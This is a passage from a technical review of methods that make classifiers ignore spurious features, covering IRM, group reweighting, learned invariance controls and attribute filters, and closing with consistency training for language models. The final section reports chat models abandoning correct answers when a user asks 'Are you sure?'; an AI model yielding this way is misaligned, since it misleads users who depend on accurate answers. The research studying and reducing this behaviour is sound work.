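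Automatic labels were a poor substitute. On images of smiling faces with a faint or bold watermark, only 20% of those the automatic tool assigned to one minority group belonged there. With automatic labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC's mean accuracy over groups was 68.8%, worse than the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

Other methods infer the groups from a biased model's mistakes. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, show why this can work. Let ρ be the share of training images in which the spurious feature agrees with the class, and suppose the model follows that feature on all but a fraction ε of images. The share of its errors that are minority images is

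(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority images make up 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Most methods of this kind still use group labels on a validation set to choose their settings, so they need fewer group labels but still need some.

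Ye and colleagues use no group labels. They weight each misclassified image by the model's uncertainty about it, retrain the last layer, and choose settings by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The table compares worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The Group DRO figures come from Jo and colleagues and the rest from Ye and colleagues.

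| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| JTT | Validation set, for settings only | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| GEORGE, which clusters representations | None | 76.2% | 52.4% |
| Uncertainty weighting | None | 92.2% | 84.4% |

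Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because Jo and colleagues list ordinary training on Waterbirds at 62.6%, ten points below the figure from Ye and colleagues. The larger gaps are more informative. Group DRO and last-layer retraining on unseen images both work well when minority examples are plentiful and their labels are correct. Some methods without group labels come close, though GEORGE barely improved on ordinary training for CelebA.

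Correcting for spurious features can also lower average accuracy a lot. On chest X-rays, with race and gender as the spurious features, uncertainty weighting raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 73.6% but lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to 79.9%. Last-layer retraining gave similar results, with 72.7% worst-group accuracy and 78.7% average accuracy.

### Why a few wrong labels do so much damage

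In the tissue example, suppose that 2% of the class labels are wrong. About ten of the 490 healthy pink images are then labelled "cancer" and join the group of pink cancers. That group had only ten real members, so about half of it is now mislabelled, and reweighting increases the influence of the mislabelled images along with that of the real pink cancers.

Inferring groups from errors has the same weakness. In the example from Garg and colleagues, correctly labelled minority images make up 72% of the model's errors. If 10% of the labels were wrong and the model still followed the spurious feature as before, those images would make up only 29% of its errors, and mislabelled majority images would make up 60%.

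Jo and colleagues measured the effect by randomly flipping training labels in Waterbirds. Their method, POTER, takes minority examples from a validation set with correct class and group labels. It gives more weight to training images whose representations closely match the minority examples of their labelled class, so a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird gets little weight. KNN-RAD, an earlier method, first corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

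| Training labels flipped | Group DRO | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

Group DRO loses almost 18 points at the first step. When only minority-group labels were wrong, KNN-RAD fell from 88.1% with 10% of them wrong to 7.5% with 60% wrong, while POTER still scored 78.3%. POTER's advantage depends on the reliable validation set. Even so, Group DRO's drop suggests that a developer should use some of the labelling budget to check the class labels of apparent exceptions before giving them extra weight.

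### Invariant risk minimization

A developer who can't label the feature but has data from several environments can use invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with the coloured digits. It divides the model into a representation φ and a final classifier w, and solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ), subject to w being the best classifier on φ in every environment e,

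where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e.

Lopez-Paz, a co-inventor of IRM, illustrates the idea with a regression. In environment e, a cause X₁ varies with standard deviation e. The target Y is X₁ plus noise of standard deviation e, and a consequence X₂ is Y plus noise of standard deviation 1. The best linear prediction from both inputs is

Ŷ = X₁ / (e² + 1) + e² X₂ / (e² + 1).

The best weights on X₁ and X₂ are both 0.5 when e is 1, but 0.1 and 0.9 when e is 3, so no single pair of weights is best in both environments. With X₁ alone, the best prediction is Ŷ = X₁ in every environment, so IRM has to drop X₂. This raises the mean squared error from 0.9 to 9 when e is 3, but it helps in a new environment with e = 0.1, where X₁ alone has an error of 0.01 and the predictor with weights 0.1 and 0.9 has an error of 0.81.

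### Why IRM often fails

Too few environments can make a spurious feature look stable. Suppose colour and background are both spurious and independent of each other once the label is known. Colour is right for 80% of images in environment A and 90% in B, while background is right for 90% in A and 80% in B. Suppose also that a representation only counts how many of the two clues point to a given label. In both environments, both clues are right for 72% of images, both are wrong for 2% and they disagree on 26%. The count therefore satisfies IRM's condition and predicts 85% of labels correctly, although it contains only spurious information. It would no longer satisfy the condition if a third environment were added where each clue was right for 70% of images.

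Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, for linear models, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than dimensions of spurious variation. A photograph's background alone can vary in many ways, and few developers have that many environments.

There is also a gap between the principle and the penalty that stands in for it. Checking directly that w is the best classifier in each environment would mean solving a new training problem at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output f by a number s and penalises the squared slope of each environment's loss at s = 1:

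(dRᵉ(s · f) / ds)² at s = 1.

This is zero when making all the scores slightly larger or smaller wouldn't reduce the loss. Requiring it to be zero gives one condition per environment, whereas the principle requires every score to mean the same thing in each environment.

Kamath and colleagues showed that the gap matters even in their simple version of the digit task, where shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%. The table gives mean squared errors and scores in the direction of the shape, where 1 is certainty.

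| Predictor | Score when clues agree | Score when clues conflict | Error in training | Error when colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Uses colour, with zero penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

The predictor in the middle row depends heavily on colour, yet its penalty is exactly zero in both environments. IRMv1 selects it over the shape-only predictor because its training error is lower, and once the colours reverse it does worse than a predictor from ordinary training. Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, such a predictor exists only if shape indicates the wrong label on less than about 15% of images. In the original coloured digits task, for which IRM became known, the figure was 25%, so the problem happened not to arise.

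*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as specialised methods, including IRM, on wider benchmarks. IRM has done better where the environments were chosen to expose a known feature, as in Lin and colleagues' tests on smiling faces.

Lopez-Paz accepts that the evidence for IRM's superiority was limited, but attributes this more to the setting than to the principle. A class label gives only a few bits per example, which is too little to identify a stable mechanism, and the exact IRM problem is so hard to solve that researchers had to approximate it. Language models produce long answers with reasoning, so comparing their answers across contexts could show where the reasoning diverges as well as whether the conclusion changes.

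He proposes a check to run when the model is used. The model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answers from each one, and extracts what the answers have in common. For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should abstain.

This applies the invariance principle in a new way, but it includes no experiment and doesn't fix IRM as a training method, so the objections to IRM still apply to image classifiers. The check also depends on the written reasoning being faithful to how the model reached its answer. As Lopez-Paz points out, contexts produced by a single model can't reveal an error present throughout its training data.

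### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Suppose a model must distinguish city cars from country cars. The car's shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time, the background 95% and a nearby object 90%, and the three are independent given the label. The best predictor adds their log-odds, which are 1.10, 2.94 and 2.20.

When a city car is on a city street with a cow beside it, the car's shape and the background together outweigh the cow by 4.04 to 2.20, so the model classifies the car correctly. If the developer makes the model ignore the background, the cow outweighs the shape by 2.20 to 1.10 and the model predicts "country car". Accuracy on cars in their usual setting beside an unusual object falls from 75% to zero, even though the weight on the object hasn't changed.

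Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found this kind of substitution in existing correction methods, using images of cars with a spurious background and a spurious object. Few datasets have only one shortcut. While looking for colour casts in the tissue images, the reproducibility study found a black bar over part of some pictures, and in its sample the bar appeared only on healthy tissue. Its automatic tool often grouped the hair-colour photographs by background colour instead of gender. A developer who corrects for one labelled feature should therefore measure reliance on other suspected shortcuts before and after the correction, since worst-group accuracy for the labelled feature alone won't reveal the substitution.

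### Strong penalties can remove useful features

A penalty meant to suppress spurious features can also make a model stop using valid ones. Suppose a bird's beak and feet both identify its species in every training photograph. A model that uses only the beak can satisfy an invariance penalty, but it fails on a bird whose beak is hidden.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this over-invariance. If Z is the full set of stable features and O is a part of it, O is over-invariant when

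E[Y | O] = E[Y | Z] in training, but E[Y | O] ≠ E[Y | Z] at test.

Researchers trained models on artificial data with eight stable and eight spurious inputs, using IRMv1 and VREx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. To see how strongly the models encoded different inputs, they then set all but a chosen few to zero and measured the size of the resulting representation. Both methods encoded some of the stable inputs much more weakly than others. Ordinary networks also learn redundant features unevenly, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the penalties caused it.

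Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add contrastive learning, which encourages the model to keep more detail. They report that this improved several invariance methods in tests on images, text and graphs. A developer can check for the problem by testing the original and corrected models on inputs where one of the valid clues is missing, such as images of birds with their beaks out of view. If the corrected model does worse than the original, the developer can lower the penalty.

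## Training one model whose invariances can be changed for each task

Retraining the last layer gives each task its own invariances, but each new layer can only reweight the features the encoder provides, and it needs suitable data to learn which ones to ignore. A developer can instead give the encoder a second input that specifies which features to ignore. The developer trains the encoder once with many settings of this input, then changes the setting for each task without changing the encoder's weights. Methods of this kind differ in how well the input controls the encoder's invariances, who sets it, and what information they use to set it.

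### A vector with one entry for each invariance

In *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision*, Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2023) build on contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns to ignore whatever its augmentations change. They give the encoder a vector i with one entry for each type of augmentation. An entry of 1 means the encoder should ignore that change, and 0 means it should stay sensitive to it. "Amortised" means that the invariances are learned once, in advance.

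In the simplest version, one entry covers changes of appearance, such as colour and blur, and the other covers spatial changes, such as crops and flips. Each step of pre-training works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a vector at random: ignore appearance, ignore spatial changes, or ignore both.
2. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, using only the augmentations that the vector marks with a 1.
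3. The encoder receives the copies together with the vector.
4. The algorithm adjusts the encoder as in ordinary contrastive learning.

When the encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, a second network (a hypernetwork) takes the vector as input and outputs the encoder's weights. When the encoder is a vision transformer, a small network turns the vector into an extra token, which the transformer processes along with the pieces of the image.

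When a new task arrives, the developer freezes this machinery and fits only the vector and a linear head Φ to the task's n labelled examples:

(i\*, Φ\*) = the values that minimise (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(Φ · h(xⱼ; i), yⱼ),

where h is the encoder and ℓ the loss. The entries can now take any value between 0 and 1. Nobody has to say which invariances the task needs, because the algorithm infers them from the labelled examples.

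*HyperInvariances*, an earlier paper by Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2022), demonstrates this inference in a small experiment. They pre-trained a network on rotated and randomly coloured digits, then applied it to KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, which they altered in the same way. The two new tasks were to name the character and to estimate its rotation. They compared the network with an ordinary encoder shared between the same pre-training tasks.

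| Examples per class | Naming: learned invariance to rotation, colour | Naming: accuracy (ordinary encoder) | Rotation: learned invariance to rotation, colour | Rotation: accuracy (ordinary encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61, 0.65 | 33.3% (22.8%) | 0.35, 0.75 | 55.8% (45.7%) |
| 50 | 0.63, 0.80 | 49.2% (46.7%) | 0.02, 0.93 | 81.1% (74.1%) |
| 200 | 0.72, 0.91 | 54.2% (48.0%) | 0.00, 0.90 | 86.9% (83.0%) |

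For both tasks, the model became strongly invariant to colour, which was irrelevant to them. It turned off its invariance to rotation only for the rotation task. Ten examples per class were enough to move the entries in the right direction, but not to determine their values precisely.

The 2023 paper tested the method on ten tasks with photographs. Three require predicting positions (two sets of facial landmarks and one of body poses), and seven require recognition. The baselines start from an encoder trained with MoCo, a common contrastive method, and either train only a linear head or fine-tune the whole encoder for as long as the new method takes. The table shows the average of the published scores within each group, with R² treated as a percentage.

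| Encoder | Method | Position tasks | Recognition tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Linear head | 68.4 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Fine-tuning | 73.8 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Vector and linear head | 79.1 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| Transformer | Linear head | 72.9 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| Transformer | Fine-tuning | 77.5 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| Transformer | Vector and linear head | 80.0 | 70.9 | 73.7 |

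The vector's whole advantage over fine-tuning comes from the position tasks. On recognition, fine-tuning was slightly better with the ResNet and clearly better with the transformer, where adding the vector to a linear head gave no improvement on average. The vector lowered the ResNet's score on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% with the linear head alone to 81.3%. This makes sense because the usual mixture of augmentations already suits recognition, leaving the vector little to correct.

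The vector helps most when labelled data are scarce. With 5% of the training data for facial landmarks, the transformer reached an R² of 0.331, compared with 0.150 for a linear head and 0.110 for fine-tuning. On body pose the figures were 0.480, 0.291 and 0.240. Fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights, whereas the vector has only two entries. The vector can also have more entries. With another contrastive method, SimCLR, a version with five separate augmentations, which gives 26 usable combinations, averaged 68.1, compared with 67.1 for the version with two.

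### What the vector learns from biased data

The weakness of this method is that it selects the vector by minimising the loss on the task's own training data, and a spurious feature lowers that loss. In the coloured digits example, even if one entry of the vector controlled invariance to colour perfectly, minimising the loss would favour a setting that lets the model use colour.

| Colour entry | Best training accuracy | Lowest training log loss | Test accuracy |
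|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignore colour) | 75% | 0.81 bits | 75% |
| 0 (stay sensitive to colour) | 85% | 0.51 bits | 10% |

Gradient descent on the training loss will push the entry towards 0, which keeps the shortcut, because the shortcut helps predict the training labels. The training loss doesn't indicate which of the predictive features will fail to predict the labels in new data.

None of the published experiments tests whether the invariance vector can learn to ignore a shortcut, meaning a spurious feature that predicts the label in the training data. Chavhan and colleagues coloured their digits and characters at random, so colour carried no information about the label and using it did not help lower the loss. Learning to ignore such a feature is easier than learning to ignore a shortcut.

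The theory in the 2023 paper doesn't cover shortcuts either. Chavhan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected loss for a new task: the training loss, plus a term for the linear head, plus

3M √(ln(|I| / δ) / 2n),

where M is the largest possible loss, |I| the number of possible vectors and 1 − δ the confidence level. With 50,000 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% confidence, choosing among 32 vectors instead of using a fixed one adds less than 0.01. So learning the vector creates little risk of overfitting, and for CIFAR-10 the guaranteed error fell from 0.78 with a linear head to 0.67. But the bound concerns new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so the rule that follows colour could satisfy it and still fail the test.

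A developer who knows that colour is spurious can avoid the problem by setting the colour entry to 1 by hand and fitting only the head. A developer who is unsure could train a head for each candidate vector on the biased data, then choose between the vectors using a few labelled images from the conditions in which the model will be used. On 20 of these images from the digit task, the head that ignores colour would get about 15 right and the head that uses colour about 2. This takes far fewer labels than relearning the whole task, because the labels are needed only to choose a handful of settings. In both cases, the head could still use any colour information that the encoder fails to remove.

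### Setting the invariance with example pairs

Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Symmetries*, leave the task's labels out of the choice. In their method, ContextSSL, the user supplies a context, a series of examples that each consist of

(x, a, y),

where x is an image, y is a transformed version of it and a describes the transformation. An encoder turns the images into representations, and a small transformer reads the whole series. Nothing is retrained when the user changes the context.

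Suppose x and y show the same object, but its rotation and the colours of the scene have changed. The training algorithm rewards the transformer for producing similar outputs for (x, a) and for y. If a includes the change in rotation, the transformer can predict the rotation in y, so training favours keeping rotation in the output. If a leaves out the change in colour, the transformer can't predict the colour in y, and keeping colour in the output only makes the two outputs harder to match. The user can therefore make the transformer sensitive to a transformation by including its parameters in a, or invariant to it by leaving them out while still varying the feature.

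Gupta and colleagues tested this on 3DIEBench, a set of computer-generated objects with recorded rotations, lighting colours and floor colours. They measured how well a predictor could use the representations of two images to recover the change in rotation or colour between them. The figures are R² values, all from the same model.

| Context length | Rotation context: rotation | Rotation context: colour | Colour context: rotation | Colour context: colour |
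|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.734 | 0.908 | 0.735 | 0.908 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.664 | 0.614 | 0.981 |
| 14 | 0.743 | 0.037 | 0.389 | 0.985 |
| 30 | 0.743 | 0.023 | 0.345 | 0.986 |
| 126 | 0.744 | 0.046 | 0.344 | 0.986 |

With no context, the model keeps information about both colour and rotation. A rotation context removes nearly all the colour information, but a colour context makes rotation only about half as predictable. The model's classification accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 85.3% for SimCLR and 81.0% for SimCLR with the same transformer attached, so most of the loss seems to come from the transformer.

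### Two safeguards against shortcuts in the context

The transformer could also learn a shortcut during training, because each example's (x, a) comes just before its y in the series. It could produce matching outputs by copying from (x, a) and learn nothing about the transformation. Gupta and colleagues therefore hide each example's (x, a) while the transformer processes its y.

The context can still leak which halves match, because the two halves of a matching example now have the same earlier examples as context, while halves of different examples have different ones. The transformer could distinguish matches from mismatches by comparing, say, the averages of those earlier examples. To prevent this, the algorithm also hides earlier examples at random, and hiding 90% of them worked best. Under a long rotation context, colour had an R² of 0.807 without the random hiding and 0.046 with it.

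The other safeguard prevents the model from ignoring a altogether. An encoder that discards both rotation and colour can match x with y perfectly well, and the context then has no effect. An auxiliary predictor counters this by trying to recover the transformation that produced y from x and a. The total loss is

L = L_contrastive + λ L_predictor,

where λ sets the predictor's weight. Without the predictor, R² stayed at about 0.23 for rotation and zero for colour under every context.

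### Why the invariance stays partial

Because of the random hiding, at a context length of 126 the transformer receives only about 13 visible items on average during training, but all 126 in use. On CIFAR-10, where the transformations were crops and blurs, the R² for blur under a crop context fell from 0.920 with no context to 0.624 at length 14, then rose to 0.694 at length 126. Gupta and colleagues attribute the rise to the model never having trained on so many visible examples.

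This doesn't explain why even the lowest value is so high compared with SimCLR, which has no switch and had an R² of only 0.371 for blur. A likely reason is that the loss counts every position in the series, including the first, where the model has no information yet about what the user wants. The encoder therefore has to keep everything, and the transformer has to suppress the unwanted part afterwards.

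Rotation may also be harder to remove than colour, because turning a solid object changes which of its sides are visible. SIE, an earlier method that requires a separate training run for each choice of invariance, still had an R² of 0.304 for rotation when trained to keep only colour, close to ContextSSL's 0.344. But these figures measure how well the change in rotation between two images can be predicted. For predicting the rotation of individual images, ContextSSL's R² was 0.685 with the longest colour context, down from 0.838 with no context, while SIE's was 0.560. If rotation were a shortcut in some task, a head trained on ContextSSL's representation would still have access to much of the information about it.

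ContextSSL avoids the main objection to a learned vector because biased labels are not used to set the invariance. But the user has to know which transformation is irrelevant. The objection would apply again if the user chose the context by its score on biased data.

### What followed these two methods

The tests of the invariance vector and ContextSSL used encoders that are small by today's standards, and later work has mostly used a different approach. *seq-JEPA* (2025) learns from sequences of views and the actions that connect them, and produces separate invariant and equivariant representations. It matched or outperformed earlier methods on tasks that need either kind. With such a model, as with SplitJEPA, a developer chooses which part a task should use, without having to make the encoder suppress anything.

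Separate invariant and equivariant heads tend to learn some of the same features. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* addresses this duplication by adding small shared networks after the encoder and weighting each one's contribution by a score that depends on the training objective and the input. The scores determine how much each objective uses each network during training, but they don't identify which features are spurious in a later task.

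### One extra input that selects an exact symmetry

One model can have exact invariances to reordering that change with the task. The order of a list might be irrelevant in one task, while in another only reversing the list is harmless, and in a third every position matters. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (Goel, Lim and colleagues, March 2026) uses one network for all three.

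They start with a network h that has two inputs, the data x and an auxiliary object v, and that treats every ordering alike as long as both inputs are reordered together:

h(gx, gv) = g h(x, v) for every reordering g.

For a given task, the developer chooses a v that stays the same under exactly the reorderings that should be harmless. These form a subgroup G, a smaller group inside the group of all reorderings. The task's model is f(x) = h(x, v), with v held fixed. For any g in G,

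f(gx) = h(gx, v) = h(gx, gv) = g h(x, v) = g f(x).

The second step replaces v with gv, which is allowed because g leaves v unchanged. The third step uses the property of h. So f is equivariant to every reordering in G, whatever the network's weights. For a reordering outside G, v and gv differ, so the second step fails. If h always gives different outputs for different values of v, the model has no other symmetries. A final layer that adds up the outputs turns the equivariance into invariance.

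A transformer's positional encoding is a familiar example of an auxiliary input. It breaks all the symmetry between positions by marking each one differently. Other auxiliary inputs can keep some symmetries and break others.

### Building the input for a path of four nodes

The remaining problem is to find a suitable v. Goel and colleagues label every ordered pair of positions and give two pairs the same label if some reordering in G turns one into the other. Take a path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, in a task where only reading it backwards is harmless. Reversal exchanges 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. It turns the pair (1, 2) into (4, 3), so these two share a label, as do (1, 3) and (4, 2). Continuing until every pair has a label gives eight labels:

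| | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From 1** | A | B | C | D |
| **From 2** | E | F | G | H |
| **From 3** | H | G | F | E |
| **From 4** | D | C | B | A |

Reversing the path leaves this table unchanged, and no other reordering preserves all the labels. For example, exchanging only nodes 1 and 2 would put F where A was, so the network can detect that change.

The number of labels depends on the symmetry. If every ordering is equivalent, two labels are enough, one for "the same node" and one for "a different node". If only cyclic shifts are harmless, there are four labels, one for each distance around the circle. If no reordering is harmless, each of the 16 pairs needs its own label. The network learns a vector for each label and uses it whenever information passes from one node to another. To switch tasks, the developer changes the table and its learned vectors and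 keeps the rest of the network.

Labels on pairs can't represent every subgroup. The construction gives the 2-closure of G, the largest group that sorts the pairs into the same sets. For reversal this is G itself, but for the even reorderings (those made of an even number of exchanges) it is the group of all reorderings. In the four-node path, any pair of nodes can move to any other pair in two ways, which differ by an exchange of the remaining two nodes, so one of the two is always even. The even reorderings therefore need the same two labels as all reorderings, and the network can't distinguish odd reorderings from even ones.

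Goel and colleagues confirmed this failure with lists of seven numbers, where the task was to say whether the order was odd or even. The network with pair labels had a test loss of 0.69, the same as guessing, while a network with no built-in symmetry reached 0.28. Labels on triples or larger sets would capture more subgroups, but the number of labels to store grows as nᴷ for sets of K items.

Choosing too small a group is less risky, because training can recover a missing symmetry by making the vectors for different labels alike. In a task about which elements two lists share, the researchers did not specify that the lists can be swapped, but the learned vectors converged on that symmetry anyway.

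### How much the exact symmetry helped

On artificial tasks with lists, the correct symmetry usually helped. The table gives test errors for four of them, where lower is better.

| Task | 8,000 examples: symmetry built in | 8,000 examples: none | 16,000 examples: symmetry built in | 16,000 examples: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the elements two lists share | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.077 |
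| Detect a short palindrome | 0.250 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| Check capitalisation | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.063 |
| Find the longest possible palindrome | 0.138 | 0.152 | 0.110 | 0.130 |

The palindrome differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Training one network on three tasks together also had mixed results. It clearly helped on the shared-elements task when data were scarce, but made little difference on the other two.

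On real data, imposing symmetry sometimes increased error. When estimating the three-dimensional positions of a person's joints from their positions in an image, the best model with no symmetry had an error of 33.39, and the best one that treated left and right as interchangeable had 38.80. More permissive symmetries gave even larger errors. In predicting traffic on Los Angeles highways, treating sensors as interchangeable within two large groups gave an error of 2.69, and using nine smaller groups gave 2.77. For an image task, sharing position marks within patches of 3 × 3 pixels raised accuracy from 81.8% to 82.7%, which is within the variation between runs.

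So this mechanism lets a developer fully control whether the symmetry holds, but it doesn't help them decide whether it should. The version that Goel and colleagues tested applies only to reorderings. It could make a model ignore the order of a list in one task and use it in another, but it couldn't make a model ignore a spurious feature such as a pasture in the background of a photo.

### Filters for attributes that no program can change

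A recommendation service can't generate a version of a customer with the same tastes and a different gender, so it has no transformation to train on, but it may have labels for gender. In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) propose a way for each user to choose which attributes the system ignores. They imagine a button labeled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies".

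The system represents each user u by a list of numbers, ENC(u). For every attribute k there is a small network f_k, a filter that removes information about it. If a user asks the system to ignore a set S of attributes, the system averages the outputs of the corresponding filters:

C(u, S) = (1 / |S|) Σ f_k(ENC(u)), summed over the attributes k in S.

During training, an adversary for each attribute tries to predict it from the average of the filters' outputs, and the filters learn to make the adversaries fail while keeping the recommendations accurate. The algorithm draws a random set of attributes at each step so that the filters learn to work in combination. If they were trained separately, averaging wouldn't work, because one filter would remove only gender and another only age, and the average of their outputs would still contain both.

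To check the filtering, Bose and Hamilton trained new classifiers to predict the attributes from the filtered representations. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the score for predicting gender fell from 0.712 to 0.511, where guessing would score 0.5. The scores for age and occupation fell slightly below what a classifier would get by always choosing the most common group. Filtering out all three attributes raised the error in predicted ratings from 0.865 to 1.01, or about 17%.

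The researchers tested new combinations on Reddit data, using ten attributes that recorded whether a user had commented in particular communities. Ten attributes can be combined in 1,023 ways. The researchers held out a tenth of the combinations during training, and the attributes were only slightly easier to predict under those than under the combinations used in training (by 0.025 on the same scale). On Freebase, a database of facts, the attributes were relevant to the main task and the filters did much worse. Scores for predicting the attributes fell only from 0.97–0.99 to 0.77–0.81, while the average rank of the right answer worsened from 285 to 542.

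The filters are meant to make the representation independent of the attribute across all users. Veitch and colleagues showed that this is the right condition only for some causal structures. If men and women in the data differ in their tastes, full independence also removes information about taste that is useful for recommendations.

Later versions attach the removable part to a language model. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022) learns a sparse set of changes δ_k to the model's weights θ for each attribute. The operator runs the model with θ for ordinary use, θ + δ_gender to remove gender information, or θ + δ_gender + δ_age to remove age information too. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) trains an adapter, a small module inserted between the model's layers, to remove each attribute, and combines the adapters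 with another layer. Removing the adapters restores the original model exactly, so performance doesn't drop on tasks that legitimately need the attribute.

### Giving each predicted attribute its own first layer

Sometimes one model has to predict several attributes of the same image, and its prediction of each attribute should not depend on the others. A model that has seen only yellow apples and green bananas should still recognise a green apple as both green and an apple. Hu and colleagues found that heads sharing an encoder rely more on one another's features, which makes this harder.

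Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, split the network so that the prediction for attribute i is

fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(m(hᵢ(x))).

Each attribute has its own small encoder hᵢ and its own head gᵢ, and all attributes share the large middle part m. In the experiments, hᵢ was only the first layer of a ResNet-18. The experiments compared this model with an ordinary ResNet-18 and with fully separate networks, on combinations of attributes missing from the training data.

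| Dataset | Ordinary network | Separate first layers | Fully separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| **Extra parameters** | | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |

Separate first layers raised accuracy by an average of 23.4 points across the study's six datasets. That is a large gain for such a small change, though the datasets are mostly simple artificial scenes.

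The theory behind Attribute Invariant Networks guarantees less invariance than the name suggests. It proves that errors in naming the colour never alter the first layer used for shape. But if yellow predicts "apple" in the training data, errors in naming the shape can still train that layer to detect yellow. The middle part of the network also learns from all the attributes at once. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that the design promotes independence but does not guarantee it. The design also requires labels for every attribute. Its invariances follow from the list of things to predict, so nobody can change them afterwards.

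### Only the invariances someone prepared

Each of these mechanisms needs some preparation before a task can use it, which limits the invariances on offer.

| Mechanism | Who sets the invariance for a task | Information used to set it | What someone must prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance vector | The training algorithm, or the developer by hand | The task's labelled examples, or knowledge of the task | A program for each change, used in pre-training |
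| Context examples | The user | Pairs that include or omit a transformation's parameters | A program or recorded values for each change, used in pre-training |
| Labels on pairs of positions | The developer | Known symmetries of the task | A base network that treats all orderings alike |
| Attribute filters | The user or operator | A list of attributes to ignore | Labels for each attribute |
| Separate first layers | The developer | The list of attributes to predict | Labels for every attribute |

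An encoder with entries for appearance and spatial changes has none for the metal token in the chest X-rays. The nearest setting is probably invariance to crops and shifts, which might weaken the token as a clue but could also discard the location of a shadow on the lung. Learning the vector from more X-rays wouldn't help, because no value of it makes the encoder ignore only the token. ContextSSL has the same limit, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only hand-crafted transformations.

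Designs that add a removable part are easier to extend. With the 2022 method for removing attributes, an operator who discovers the token after the core model is finished could label it on existing scans and train a new set of weight changes to remove it. This again requires labels, with the same difficulties of rare exceptions and wrong labels, but it leaves the core model and its other uses unchanged.

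## Training language models and reward models to ignore cues

A cue is text in a prompt that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. Language models often follow cues. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a user who just asks "Are you sure?" can make a chat model abandon between 10% and 80% of its right answers, depending on the model and how the user phrases the challenge.

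Cues are easier to work with than image backgrounds because a developer can insert or delete one without changing the rest of the prompt. Every question therefore yields a counterfactual pair with almost no effort. To use these pairs in consistency training, the developer records how the original model responds to the clean prompt, then trains the model to respond the same way when the cue is present. Nobody has to supply the right answer, because the target is the original model's own response to the clean prompt.

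### Four ways to match the clean response

Suppose a model answers D to a question but switches to B when the user suggests B. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, the developer fine-tunes the model to reproduce its original answer, D, when the prompt includes the suggestion. The model is trained to match that answer token by token, where a token is a word or piece of a word.

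Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the numbers the model computes along the way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, define its loss as the average over tokens t and layers l of

‖hₜₗ(cued prompt) − h⁰ₜₗ(clean prompt)‖²,

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h⁰ for those of the original model. The two prompts differ in length, so ACT compares only the run of tokens at the end that both share. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, the model's behaviour diverged.

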